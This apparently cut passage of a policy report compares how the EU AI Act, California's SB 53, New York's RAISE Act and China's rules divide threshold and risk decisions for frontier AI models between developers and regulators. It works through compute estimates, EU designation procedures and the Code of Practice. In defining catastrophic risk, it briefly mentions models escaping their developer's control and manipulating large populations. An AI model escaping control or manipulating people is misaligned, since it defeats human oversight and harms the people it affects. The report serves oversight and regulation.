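# Who decides when an AI model is dangerous enough to regulate: firms and regulators under the EU AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and China's rules

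## What a threshold decision consists of

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time, such as the large language models behind chatbots and software agents. Since 2023 several governments have written rules aimed at these models. Most of the rules rely on thresholds of computing power, revenue or dangerous capability, above which a developer has to test its model, publish the results, add safeguards or keep the model off the market.

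Someone has to set each threshold and judge whether a model has reached it, and that judgement can be wrong. The European Union, California, New York and China each divide this work differently between developers and the state. The division matters because the developer knows the most about its model but also gains the most from a lenient finding, which lets it release sooner and spend less on safeguards. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) attributes California's heavy reliance on companies' expertise to their greater knowledge of the models.

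### The four laws

The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its duties for companies that provide general-purpose AI models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, according to its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Only the Commission can enforce these duties, which it does through its AI Office. The lawyer Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. The Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models concern "systemic risk", its term for large-scale harm that the most capable models can cause.

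California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and the law has been in force since 1 January 2026. It deals with "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from the control of its developer or user, according to the statute's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). California has no single AI regulator. The Office of Emergency Services collects incident reports and risk summaries, the Attorney General sues for penalties, and the Department of Technology advises the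 Legislature on the law's definitions. The Attorney General and a state senator have introduced a bill to slow AI development and manage its risks better, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026).

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it. The amended version, which Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, takes over much of California's wording, as the law firm Cooley, in *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, describes. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so in December 2026 developers are still preparing for it. A new office inside the state's Department of Financial Services will run the law, and the Attorney General will sue over most violations. (Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, which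 AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) sets beside the other two.)

China's rules are older and apply to services that a company offers to the public in China, whatever the size of the underlying model. The lead authority is the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, which issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services with six other agencies in July 2023. The measures took effect on 15 August 2023.

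### Training compute and two example models

The EU, California and New York decide which models to cover mainly by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each a single addition or multiplication. Article 51 in the European Commission's consolidated text of the AI Act sets the EU threshold at 10^25 operations. California and New York set theirs at 10^26, ten times higher.

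Training compute, counted in operations, serves as a proxy for a model's capability. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission, lists its advantages. More compute has tended to produce more capable models. A developer can estimate the figure before training begins, and outsiders can check it to some extent. Compute also costs money, so a compute threshold mostly spares small firms. How well compute still tracks capability is disputed.

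For many language models the estimate takes one line:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute, P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of training tokens (the word fragments in the training text, with repeats counted each time). The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. The formula suits "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token. For models that use only a fraction of their parameters at a time, P should be the number in use.

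The Commission's guidelines give the example of a small language model with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. Its training compute comes to 7.5 × 10^22 operations, less than a hundredth of the EU threshold. Two hypothetical models are much closer to the relevant thresholds.

Model A has 1 trillion parameters, and its maker trains it on 40 trillion tokens. That gives 6 × 10^12 × (4 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^26 operations, which is above both the EU threshold and the one used in California and New York.

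Model B has 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. That gives 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations, which is above only the EU line.

In this hypothetical, both models are dense, each is the largest its maker has trained, and each maker earns over $500 million a year. Both makers sincerely, though perhaps mistakenly, believe their model is safe.

A developer can check such figures against an estimate based on its hardware, which the guidelines also allow. This estimate multiplies the number of chips by the time they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. The Commission's example uses Nvidia's H100 chip, with a peak of 989 trillion operations a second and 50% utilisation. On those assumptions, 100,000 chips would take about 56 days to train Model A and a little over 8 days to train Model B.

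Both figures are estimates, and the guidelines accept an error of up to 30%. Model A could therefore be as low as 1.7 × 10^26 and Model B as high as 4.7 × 10^25, but both would stay on the same side of every threshold. A model estimated at 1.1 × 10^26 could fall on either side of the 10^26 threshold.

Counting rules can matter more than measurement error. The Commission wants developers to include, as a rule, all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities, including the generation of private synthetic training data, even samples that were discarded. The count excludes safety testing, failed experiments and the training of a larger "parent" model whose outputs the developer used to teach the new one. California and New York count the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Model B could therefore cross the states'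 threshold without any change in its size if its developer used more than 6.4 × 10^25 further operations on reinforcement learning, taking the total above 10^26.

Both states call a firm that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations a "frontier developer". If the firm and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, it is a "large frontier developer" and has heavier duties. The maker of Model A is a large frontier developer, but the maker of Model B is not a frontier developer, despite its revenue.

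| Law | Coverage line | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act (systemic-risk duties) | More than 10^25 operations | Inside | Inside |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations; extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Inside, with extra duties | Outside |
| New York RAISE Act | Same as California, from 1 January 2027 | Inside, with extra duties | Outside |
| China's Interim Measures | Generative AI service open to the public in China; no compute line | Inside if its maker offers it there | Inside if its maker offers it there |

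### Four decisions

The phrase "setting the threshold" tends to cover four separate decisions. For each one, it helps to ask who proposes an answer, who decides, who can override the decision, who can only punish the developer, and who can revise the rule for later models. The answers often differ within a single law.

The coverage threshold determines which models or firms a law applies to. It put Model A under three of these laws and Model B under one. In the EU and the two states, legislators wrote the number into the statute. The Commission can amend the EU figure itself through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the Legislature, which must vote to adopt them. Its recommendations are due every year, the first by 1 January 2027. Earlier drafts of the bill would have let the Attorney General rewrite the definitions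 directly, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

Legal coverage is weak evidence that a model is dangerous, because a model can be covered for its size and still be useless to a terrorist. A separate risk threshold sets the level of dangerous capability or risk at which a covered model needs safeguards or must not be released. A developer might set it, for instance, at the point where a model could guide someone with a biology degree through making a known pathogen. In California and New York, the developer both proposes and decides this threshold, while the statute fixes only the scale and kind of harm that count as catastrophic.

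Someone then has to make the crossing decision by comparing the actual model with each line. This is far easier for coverage than for risk. Anyone with Model A's parameter and token counts can redo the multiplication. To judge its risk, the developer has to choose tests, decide how much effort to put into drawing out the model's capabilities, and interpret middling scores. Two competent teams could run the same tests on Model A and disagree about what the results mean.

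In the EU, California and New York, the developer is the first to decide whether the law covers its model. EU law attaches to that decision a rebuttable presumption, a legal conclusion that holds unless the firm proves otherwise. Model A's maker must notify the Commission and may try to prove that its model is an exception.

The remaining decision is what must happen once a model crosses a threshold, and the laws differ on this. In the EU, classifying a model as one with systemic risk is enough to require its provider to evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and tampering. In California, much depends on the frontier AI framework, the document in which a large frontier developer sets out how it defines, assesses and manages catastrophic risk. Model A's maker must do what its framework says it will do with any model above its risk threshold,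 whether that is delaying the model or only adding monitoring.

### Override and punishment

An override is a regulator's power to replace a developer's decision with its own. A power to punish lets the state penalize the developer afterwards but does not change the decision. Summaries of AI laws often call both "enforcement", although they affect a model already in use differently.

The EU has both. Under Article 52 in the European Commission's consolidated text, the Commission can designate a model as presenting systemic risk even if it is below the compute threshold. For example, it could designate a model trained with 8 × 10^24 operations if that model turned out to match the leading ones. The Commission has stronger powers over covered models. According to a guide to the Act published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, the Commission can require a provider to reduce the risk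 after an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk. It can also require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A provider that ignores a required measure can be fined for that alone.

SB 53 provides only for punishment. California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation on four grounds: a missing or deficient document, a false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or the framework, an unreported incident, or a failure to follow the developer's own framework. New York's RAISE Act lists nearly the same grounds and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

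Suppose that Model A's maker tests it as its framework prescribes, concludes in good faith that it is below the risk threshold, and releases it. A state expert reads the same results and concludes that it is above the threshold. Under the text of SB 53, the maker has probably broken no rule, because it published its documents and followed its framework, and the law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. Even if the Attorney General found a violation and won, the maker would pay a penalty, and Model A would stay on the market unless the maker chose to withdraw it. In the EU, the Commission could order the withdrawal. The gap is wider for Model B, which neither state's law covers.

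The prospect of punishment can still affect decisions if the expected cost is high enough. For a developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue, the maximum fine is $1.5 billion in the EU and $1 million per violation in California. The effect of an override power depends on how ready the regulator is to use it. The AI Office prefers to start with technical talks with developers and keeps its formal powers for cases where talks are not enough, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*.

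## European Union: who decides that a model poses systemic risk

In the EU, the developer of a large model reports it to the European Commission, the law presumes that the model presents systemic risk, and the Commission settles any disagreement. The Commission can also classify a model that nobody reported. Article 51 of the AI Act sets the conditions for classification, and Article 52 covers reporting, objections and the Commission's decisions. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026, but the consolidated text that the Commission published afterwards marks no change in either article.

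Only a general-purpose model can be classed as posing systemic risk. Under an indicative test in the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model is probably general-purpose if its maker used more than 10^23 operations to train it and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that can only forecast the weather or play chess is not general-purpose, even if its training took ten times as many operations.

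### Two routes to classification

Under Article 51, a model is classed as posing systemic risk if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The developer owes the extra duties as soon as the model meets this condition, without anyone having to make a decision. The second is that the Commission decides the model has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact. The Commission could include a widely used model because of its impact, even if the model is some way behind the most advanced ones.

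In its guidelines, the European Commission explains that the bar for "high-impact" capabilities is not fixed and that it expects the bar to rise as the leading models improve. The definition of systemic risk depends on this bar because it covers only risks specific to high-impact capabilities. The risks must also be able to spread at scale and must significantly affect the EU market, either through the model's reach or through foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

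Comparing a model with the most advanced ones takes tests and judgement, so the Act uses the 10^25 compute threshold as a shortcut. Article 51, in the European Commission's consolidated text, presumes that any general-purpose model above the threshold has high-impact capabilities. The Commission can add benchmarks and other indicators through delegated acts, but so far the compute threshold is the only number in the article.

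A model below the compute threshold could still match the most advanced models, for instance through better training methods. Under the wording of Article 51, it would automatically be classified as posing systemic risk. But the Commission's guidelines tie the duty to report to the compute figures, so on that reading its developer would not have to report it. Unless the developer reported it voluntarily, the Commission would have to identify the model itself.

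### The duty to notify

A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold, or of it becoming known that the model will meet it. The second date usually comes first, because developers reserve chips and plan the size of a training run months ahead. The Commission therefore expects them to estimate the total compute before the main run begins. If the estimate is above 10^25 floating-point operations, the two weeks start then. If it is below, the developer must keep tracking its compute use during training and after release, because its own later training counts towards the same model.

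On the cluster of 100,000 H100 chips from the earlier example, Models A and B would each pass 10^25 operations after about 2.3 days of training. A developer that waited until its model passed that number would therefore gain very little time.

The notification must give the estimated compute to two significant figures, such as 2.4 × 10^26 for Model A, and describe how the developer estimated it. The Act's drafters explained the early deadline in a recital, part of the law's non-binding preamble. According to *Recital 112*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, early notice lets the AI Office prepare for a model's arrival and lets the developer start talking to the office. The drafters thought this especially important for open-source models, since compliance is harder to secure once anyone can download the model.

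A company that modifies someone else's model may also have to notify. According to the law firm DLA Piper, the guidelines generally presume a significant change when the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Model A, a third is 8 × 10^25 operations, far more than ordinary fine-tuning takes. DLA Piper adds that some institutions have substantially changed a model's capabilities with much less compute.

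### Arguing that a model is an exception

When a developer notifies the Commission that its model meets the threshold, it can argue that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk, but it bears the burden of proof. Under Article 52, the Commission must reject arguments that are not sufficiently substantiated and do not demonstrate the absence of systemic risk. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer that disputes its model's capabilities must present arguments that "manifestly" call the presumption into question.

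The guidelines allow two kinds of argument. One is that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, meaning that it is not among the most advanced models at the time of notification. The developer should support this with benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training is not finished. The Commission strongly advises adding details such as the model's architecture, its training data and the tools it will use. The Commission also considers how far the training compute exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations when it judges the evidence.

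Alternatively, the developer can accept that its model is among the most advanced but argue that it presents no systemic risk. This argument is hard to win because the Commission does not count safeguards. Suppose a model could help someone make a pathogen, but its developer has trained it to refuse and added filters that block such requests. In the Commission's view, the model still presents a systemic risk, which the developer must keep assessing and reducing. The filters can help the developer meet its duties but do not exempt it from them. The guidelines give no example of a highly capable model that would qualify as an exception.

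The European Commission states in the guidelines that the extra duties continue to apply while it considers a developer's arguments. If it rejects the arguments, the duties apply from when the model first met the condition. If it accepts them, the duties end only when it informs the developer. Article 52 sets no deadline for the decision, so a developer with a good case may spend months complying with rules that turn out not to fit its model. If presenting arguments suspended the duties, however, developers could postpone them by filing weak objections.

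Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must send the developer a draft decision and hear its reply. The developer can also see the Commission's file, except for other parties' secrets, and the Commission must give reasons for its final decision.

An acceptance is provisional. The developer has to notify the Commission again if the facts behind it change substantially, or if it learns that the Commission relied on seriously incomplete or misleading information. The Commission can then reverse its decision, and it can also designate the model later on other grounds.

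### Designation by the Commission

Article 52 provides for designation in two situations, with different consequences for the developer.

Under Article 52(1), the Commission can designate a model that presents systemic risk even if it was never notified of the model. The guidelines apply this power to developers that should have notified the Commission and did not. The duties then apply retroactively from when the model met the condition, and the Commission can fine the developer for failing to notify. The developer has also missed the usual chance to claim an exception, since Article 52(2) provides for developers to submit their arguments with the notification.

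Article 52(4) deals with models whose developers may have done nothing wrong. The Commission can designate one on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts. It has to find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, using the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. Four of these, as reproduced in the compliance firm Prighter's *Annex XIII*, describe the model and its training:

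- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data, measured for example in tokens
- the computation used for training, which the Commission can also infer from cost, time or energy use
- the types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences

The other three criteria, in the Act as adopted in 2024, concern performance and use:

- results on benchmarks and evaluations, including how many tasks the model can do without further training, how well it learns new ones, how autonomous it is and which tools it can use
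- its impact on the EU market through its reach, which the annex presumes once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it
- the number of registered end users

The annex's only numerical threshold is 10,000 business users, and reaching it does not by itself classify a model as posing systemic risk. The European Commission must consider all seven criteria, but the annex gives them no weights. The Commission explains in an answer about AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. It can also rewrite the criteria through delegated acts.

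The consequences for the developer depend on how its model entered the class.

| How the model enters the class | Who starts the process | When the extra duties begin | How the developer can object |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Notification of a model above 10^25 operations | Developer | When the model meets the condition | Arguments sent with the notification; court |
| Designation of a model the developer failed to report, Article 52(1) | Commission | When the model met the condition, even if that was long before | Reply before the decision; court |
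| Designation under the Annex XIII criteria, Article 52(4) | Commission, alone or after an alert | When the Commission informs the developer | Reply before the decision; reassessment after six months; court |

### The scientific panel's alerts

The panel gives outside experts a formal way to raise a concern about a model. According to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*, the panel has 60 members, most of them academics, who serve renewable two-year terms. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs it, and its members include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), which governs the panel's work, bars members from having any job or contract with an AI provider that could affect their independence.

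Any panel member can begin preparing an alert without a request from the Commission. Issuing it takes a simple majority of the whole panel, which is 31 votes when all 60 seats are filled. To request information from a developer, the member acting as rapporteur for a task needs the support of at least a third of the panel, and the AI Office then decides whether the request is necessary and proportionate. The panel therefore cannot compel a developer to provide information unless the office agrees.

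The European Commission's *Article 90* allows the panel to issue an alert if it suspects that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level or meets the conditions for classification in Article 51. Article 52(4) mentions only alerts about concrete risks as a basis for designation, although alerts about the Article 51 conditions seem the more natural basis. The mismatch probably matters little, because the Commission can act on its own initiative after reading either kind of alert.

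An alert must give reasons and describe the facts, but the Commission does not have to designate the model in response. The Commission may investigate after informing the AI Board, which represents the member states. For example, the AI Office can evaluate the model directly, with help from panel members if it wishes (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*).

### Reassessment and the courts

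A developer whose model the Commission has designated under Article 52(4) can ask for a reassessment after six months, and again six months after any decision to keep the designation. The request must give detailed, objective reasons that have arisen since the designation. The Commission must consider the request but can decline to reassess the model.

This procedure suits a model that has fallen behind. If the leading models improve quickly, a model that the Commission designated in March 2027 might no longer be close to them by September. The procedure does not help a developer that believes the Commission was wrong to designate its model, because that developer has no new reasons to offer. Article 52 also does not let the maker of a model that entered the class by notification make an equivalent request, even if newer models have since overtaken it.

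Under general EU rules, a developer can ask the General Court in Luxembourg to annul the original Commission decision addressed to it, normally within two months. The judges can strike the decision down for errors of fact, law or procedure, but they do not classify the model themselves. The decision stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it.

The closest precedent is the Digital Markets Act, an EU law on large online platforms. It also presumes that a company is covered once it passes certain numerical thresholds, and its wording on arguments "manifestly calling into question" that presumption is almost the same as the AI Act's. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, challenged its designation. In February 2024 the court refused to suspend the designation, and that July it dismissed the case. The ruling suggests that judges will take a numerical presumption seriously, although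 a platform's user count is easier to establish than an AI model's rank among its rivals.

The courts could also reject the European Commission's interpretation of the AI Act. The Commission acknowledges in its guidelines that they do not bind developers and that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A developer could argue, for example, that some safeguards are so deeply built into a model that they are among the "specific characteristics" that Article 52 allows as grounds for an exception.

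### Three models in the procedure

Model A's planned 2.4 × 10^26 operations are 24 times the threshold of 10^25. Its maker would have to notify the Commission before the main training run, and the extra duties would apply once the model passed the threshold, early in training. The maker's belief that the model is safe would not affect its classification. The maker could claim an exception, but it would have to show that a model this large was not among the most advanced. A failed training run might provide such evidence. Otherwise the claim would probably fail, and the duties would apply throughout.

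Model B has the better case. At 3.6 × 10^25 operations, it exceeds the EU threshold by a much smaller factor, and its maker could submit benchmark results showing that it trails the leading models of late 2026 by a wide margin. The maker would also have to meet the duties while it waited for an answer. If the Commission agreed, the duties would end on the day it informed the maker. If the maker then spent another 6.4 × 10^25 operations on reinforcement learning, as in the example where Model B reached the American threshold, that would almost certainly be a substantial change, and the maker would have to notify the Commission again.

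A third model, Model C, is the earlier example that falls just below the EU line, at 8 × 10^24 operations, so its maker has no duty to notify. Some months after release, outside researchers find that Model C is as good as the leading models at breaking into computer networks, and the AI Office comes to think it is dangerous. The Commission could designate it as posing systemic risk under Article 52(4), with or without an alert from the panel. The Commission would first collect evidence on the Annex XIII criteria, send the maker a draft decision and consider the reply.

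Until the Commission informed the maker of the designation, the model would stay on the market with only the lighter duties that apply to every general-purpose model. The maker would then owe the systemic-risk duties as well. It could sue within two months or ask for a reassessment after six months, but it would normally have to comply in the meantime. Designation would not remove the model from the market, but it would let the Commission use its powers over covered models.

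The outcome changes if Model C is specialised. A model that can only design proteins, for example, may not count as general-purpose, in which case the Commission could not designate it, however dangerous it was. The annex's reference to biological sequences applies only to models that can also perform a wide range of other tasks.

### No public designation by December 2026

As of early December 2026, there is no public record of the Commission designating any model or rejecting a developer's claim to an exception. The official list of models with systemic risk does not appear to be public either, although Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish one and keep it up to date. The article sets no date for the first version and lets the Commission protect trade secrets.

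Part of the procedure happens out of public view. The European Commission reports that the AI Office has been receiving information from developers since 2025. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers before the office, writes that the office asked providers of systemic-risk models additional questions in its August 2026 requests, so it must have some working view of which models belong in that class.

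The Commission may have rejected claims privately, because Article 52 does not require it to publish its decisions on individual claims. The Commission appointed the members of the new scientific panel in June 2026, and they were still working out the scope of their first projects when they met on 23 November, according to its *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. That account mentions no alert.

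The lack of designations is weak evidence about the Commission's willingness to act. Developers that notify the Commission put their own models in the systemic-risk class, so it needs its power to designate only for models that fall below the threshold or whose developers do not notify it. The lack of a published list is harder to excuse, because companies that build on a model cannot check its status in an official source and outsiders cannot tell whether the Commission has overlooked a model.

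### The case for the design and the problem of legal certainty

The Act's drafters wanted a numerical threshold that predicts capability well and a way to cover models that it misses. According to the European Commission's *Recital 111*, individual designation "complement[s]" the threshold when a model has equivalent capabilities or impact. The compute figure settles most cases with little effort, before training begins. Designation prevents a developer from avoiding the rules simply by stopping at 9 × 10^24 operations.

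The presumption also puts the burden of proof on the developer, which has the evidence, while the Commission starts with little more than a compute estimate. If the Commission had to prove that each large model was dangerous, a developer could gain by disclosing as little as possible. Instead, a developer that wants an exception has to open its records.

Lawyers for the industry object that developers cannot predict how the Commission will decide. DLA Piper describes the criteria for rebutting the presumption as "qualitative and discretionary" and notes the Commission's broad leeway to judge which models are the most advanced. The firm adds that a developer must show that worrying abilities have not emerged in its model and will not emerge later, which it may struggle to do. In *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations*, the law firm Paul, Weiss notes that the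 Commission declined to give an exhaustive method for determining systemic risk, though the firm finds the indicative criteria helpful.

The Commission responds that its guidelines provide the certainty. They aim to make clear when and how companies must comply, according to the European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president, told developers that they could now "innovate with confidence", EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models* reports. Leaving some terms open also has a practical purpose, since a fixed list of dangerous capabilities would soon be out of date. DLA Piper itself thinks the related definition of a general-purpose model is probably vague on purpose, to leave room for rapid technical change.

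The reply is stronger for designation than for rebuttal. The Annex XIII criteria are loose, so a developer below the threshold can't be sure whether the Commission will designate its model under Article 52(4). But this uncertainty does limited harm, because the developer gets a hearing before the decision and has no systemic-risk obligations until the Commission makes it.

A developer just above the line is worse off because it has to comply at once, does not know when the Commission will answer, and has no published decisions to show what a successful argument looks like. More developers are likely to be in that position. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 operations in the coming months. As their number grows, more of them will be well behind the leading models, and their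 developers will have a plausible claim to an exception. The Commission could meet much of the objection without changing the law by setting itself a deadline for answering and publishing its reasoning with trade secrets removed.

A shortage of staff could make both steps difficult. Christoph describes the unit that oversees systemic-risk models as small, and cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. With too few staff, a large model would remain under the extra duties while its provider waited for an answer to its claim, and a dangerous model below the threshold would escape them until the Commission had time to build a case.

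## European Union: who sets the risk limits for a covered model

Once classification brings a model under the EU's strictest duties, the developer sets the limit on how much risk the model may pose and explains that limit to the AI Office, which can dispute it. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to take a model off the market, even if the model is within the developer's limit.

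### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* reproduces the AI Act's duties on testing, risk reduction, incident reporting and security. The tests must include adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do harm. The article also requires the developer to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level" but doesn't say how much mitigation is enough, so halving a risk and cutting it by 99% both count as mitigation.

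The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, turns these duties into detailed steps. Independent experts wrote it, with several rounds of comments from developers and civil society. Its Safety and Security chapter is for developers of models with systemic risk. The code is voluntary, but the Commission and the AI Board have confirmed it as an adequate way to show compliance, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

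Developers can rely on the code until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A developer that follows such a standard is legally presumed to comply. Article 55 attaches no such presumption to the code, so following the code is good evidence of compliance but not a guarantee.

### Risk tiers

The *Safety & Security Chapter*, reproduced in full by the Future of Life Institute, requires each signatory to write a Safety and Security Framework, the EU counterpart of California's frontier AI framework. The signatory must complete the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission of its model, and at least two weeks before release. The AI Office then receives an unredacted copy within five business days.

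Every signatory has to cover four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions

It must also look for other systemic risks, such as threats to critical infrastructure or to democratic processes.

For each of the four risks, the developer must "define appropriate systemic risk tiers". Each tier is a level of dangerous capability that can serve as a risk threshold. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. In its framework, the developer describes the safeguards it would need at each tier and estimates when one of its models will pass the highest tier reached so far.

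The code leaves developers to set the criteria for acceptable risk. Signatories must "describe and justify" how "they will determine" whether a model's risks are acceptable, but the code does not specify how dangerous a model may be.

The developer must choose its criteria in advance, but it can update its framework later. It must explain each change in a changelog and give the AI Office the new version within five business days. The code sets no waiting period between an update and a release, so a developer could raise a tier a few days before a launch. It would have to defend the change, possibly after the model was already on sale. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, is therefore somewhat optimistic in saying that choosing criteria in advance stops developers from adjusting their tolerance for risk just before a release.

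The AI Office can use the words "appropriate" and "justify" to object to a developer's limits. The code's glossary defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or reducing systemic risk. A tier so high that no foreseeable model could reach it would fail that test. The framework must also be "state-of-the-art", which the glossary defines as going beyond accepted best practice, so a developer with much looser limits than its rivals would have trouble defending them. Because signatories must read the chapter in line with the AI Office's guidance, the office can narrow the developer's choices without amending the text.

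The code also requires the developer to leave a safety margin for weak testing, later improvements to the model and safeguards that fail, but it doesn't set the margin's size. Suppose Model A's developer asks biology graduates to plan the production of a known pathogen with the model's help. It sets a tier at 50% of the steps correct and leaves a margin of 5 percentage points, which makes the limit 45%. The graduates score 42%, so the developer concludes that the model is below the tier. With a margin of 10 points, the limit would be 40%, and the same score would put the model over it.

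*Global AI Governance Overview*, a paper from December 2025, finds that the code gives developers too little guidance on turning its requirements into a working risk management system. The code also lets developers express their risk estimates in words, such as "moderate" or "critical", which makes it hard for the AI Office to compare one developer's limits with another's.

### The decision to release

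A signatory may go ahead with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable under its own criteria. Otherwise it must add safeguards and assess the risks again, and where necessary hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Safeguards count in this decision, though not in classification, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen may go on sale if its developer can show that its filters work well enough.

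The developer explains its decision to the AI Office in a Model Report. The report must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable, state the conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold, and describe how the developer reached its decision, including whether outsiders influenced it. It must also contain all evaluation results relevant to the risks, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The office can ask for more samples. This material lets the office judge the tests itself instead of relying on the developer's summary.

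The developer must send the report to the AI Office by the day the model goes on the market, but the office does not have to approve it before release. If the office believes the developer is acting in good faith, the developer can send the full version up to 15 business days later, as long as it promptly sends an interim report with its reasons for proceeding. The developer must later update the report if, for example, a serious incident undermines those reasons. For its most capable models, it must normally send an update at least every six months.

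Outside evaluators must also test the model unless it is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or the developer searched early and found no qualified evaluator. In the second case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. Evaluators must be financially and managerially independent of the developer, but they cannot block a release. The developer sends their available reports to the AI Office with the Model Report, subject to confidentiality.

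After release, the developer must normally give some independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. It must not retaliate against evaluators who follow the code's conditions and publish their findings. An evaluator who disagrees with the developer's conclusion can therefore supply evidence that the AI Office might not have found itself.

### Responsibility inside the firm

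A developer's staff have different interests. A head of product gains from an early launch, while a risk officer's job is to find reasons for caution. Commitment 8 of the code deals with this. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published on 28 October 2026, identifies four responsibilities that a developer must allocate and describe in its framework: overseeing risk management, owning the risks, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance that it is adequate.

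The code describes one arrangement that it presumes to be sufficient. A board committee oversees risk management. Executives such as the head of research own the risks from the models they build. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors this work and may not also run research or product development. The head of internal audit, helped by outside auditors where appropriate, reports to the board on whether the system is adequate. Small and medium-sized firms can use a simpler arrangement.

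The study finds that Commitment 8's allocation of these roles needs more clarification than its provisions on resources and risk culture. It provides a checklist based on legal analysis and practice in other safety-critical industries. It also applies the EU principle of *effet utile*, which calls for reading a rule so that it has practical effect. On that reading, a chief risk officer with no staff and no access to test results would hardly satisfy the code. But the code does not give this officer a veto over a release or reserve any of the four roles for the state.

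### Signatories and the firms outside the code

The European Commission lists 21 developers that have signed the whole code, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has made the same commitments on risk limits as a full signatory. Meta declined to sign, and Christoph calls it the most prominent non-signatory among the major developers. The Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list either.

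A firm that has not signed the code must still meet the duties in Article 55 and demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance for assessment by the Commission". It can use a method other than risk tiers, but the Commission then has to judge that method without an agreed text to measure it against. Christoph adds that non-signatories can expect more requests for information and will have to answer in more detail. The Commission has said that it will concentrate on whether signatories follow the code.

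A developer that does not sign the EU's code of practice, such as Meta, may have less control over its risk limits. The code lets developers write their own criteria, and the Commission has endorsed it, but only signatories can point to it.

### The Commission's powers

The Commission's enforcement powers over models already on the market before August 2025 become fully active only in August 2027, PPC Land reports.

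| Power | Main condition |
| --- | --- |
| Request documents or information (Article 91) | The Commission asks for the documentation the Act requires, or needs other information to assess compliance |
| Evaluate the model (Article 92) | The information received is insufficient to assess compliance, or the AI Office is investigating systemic risks |
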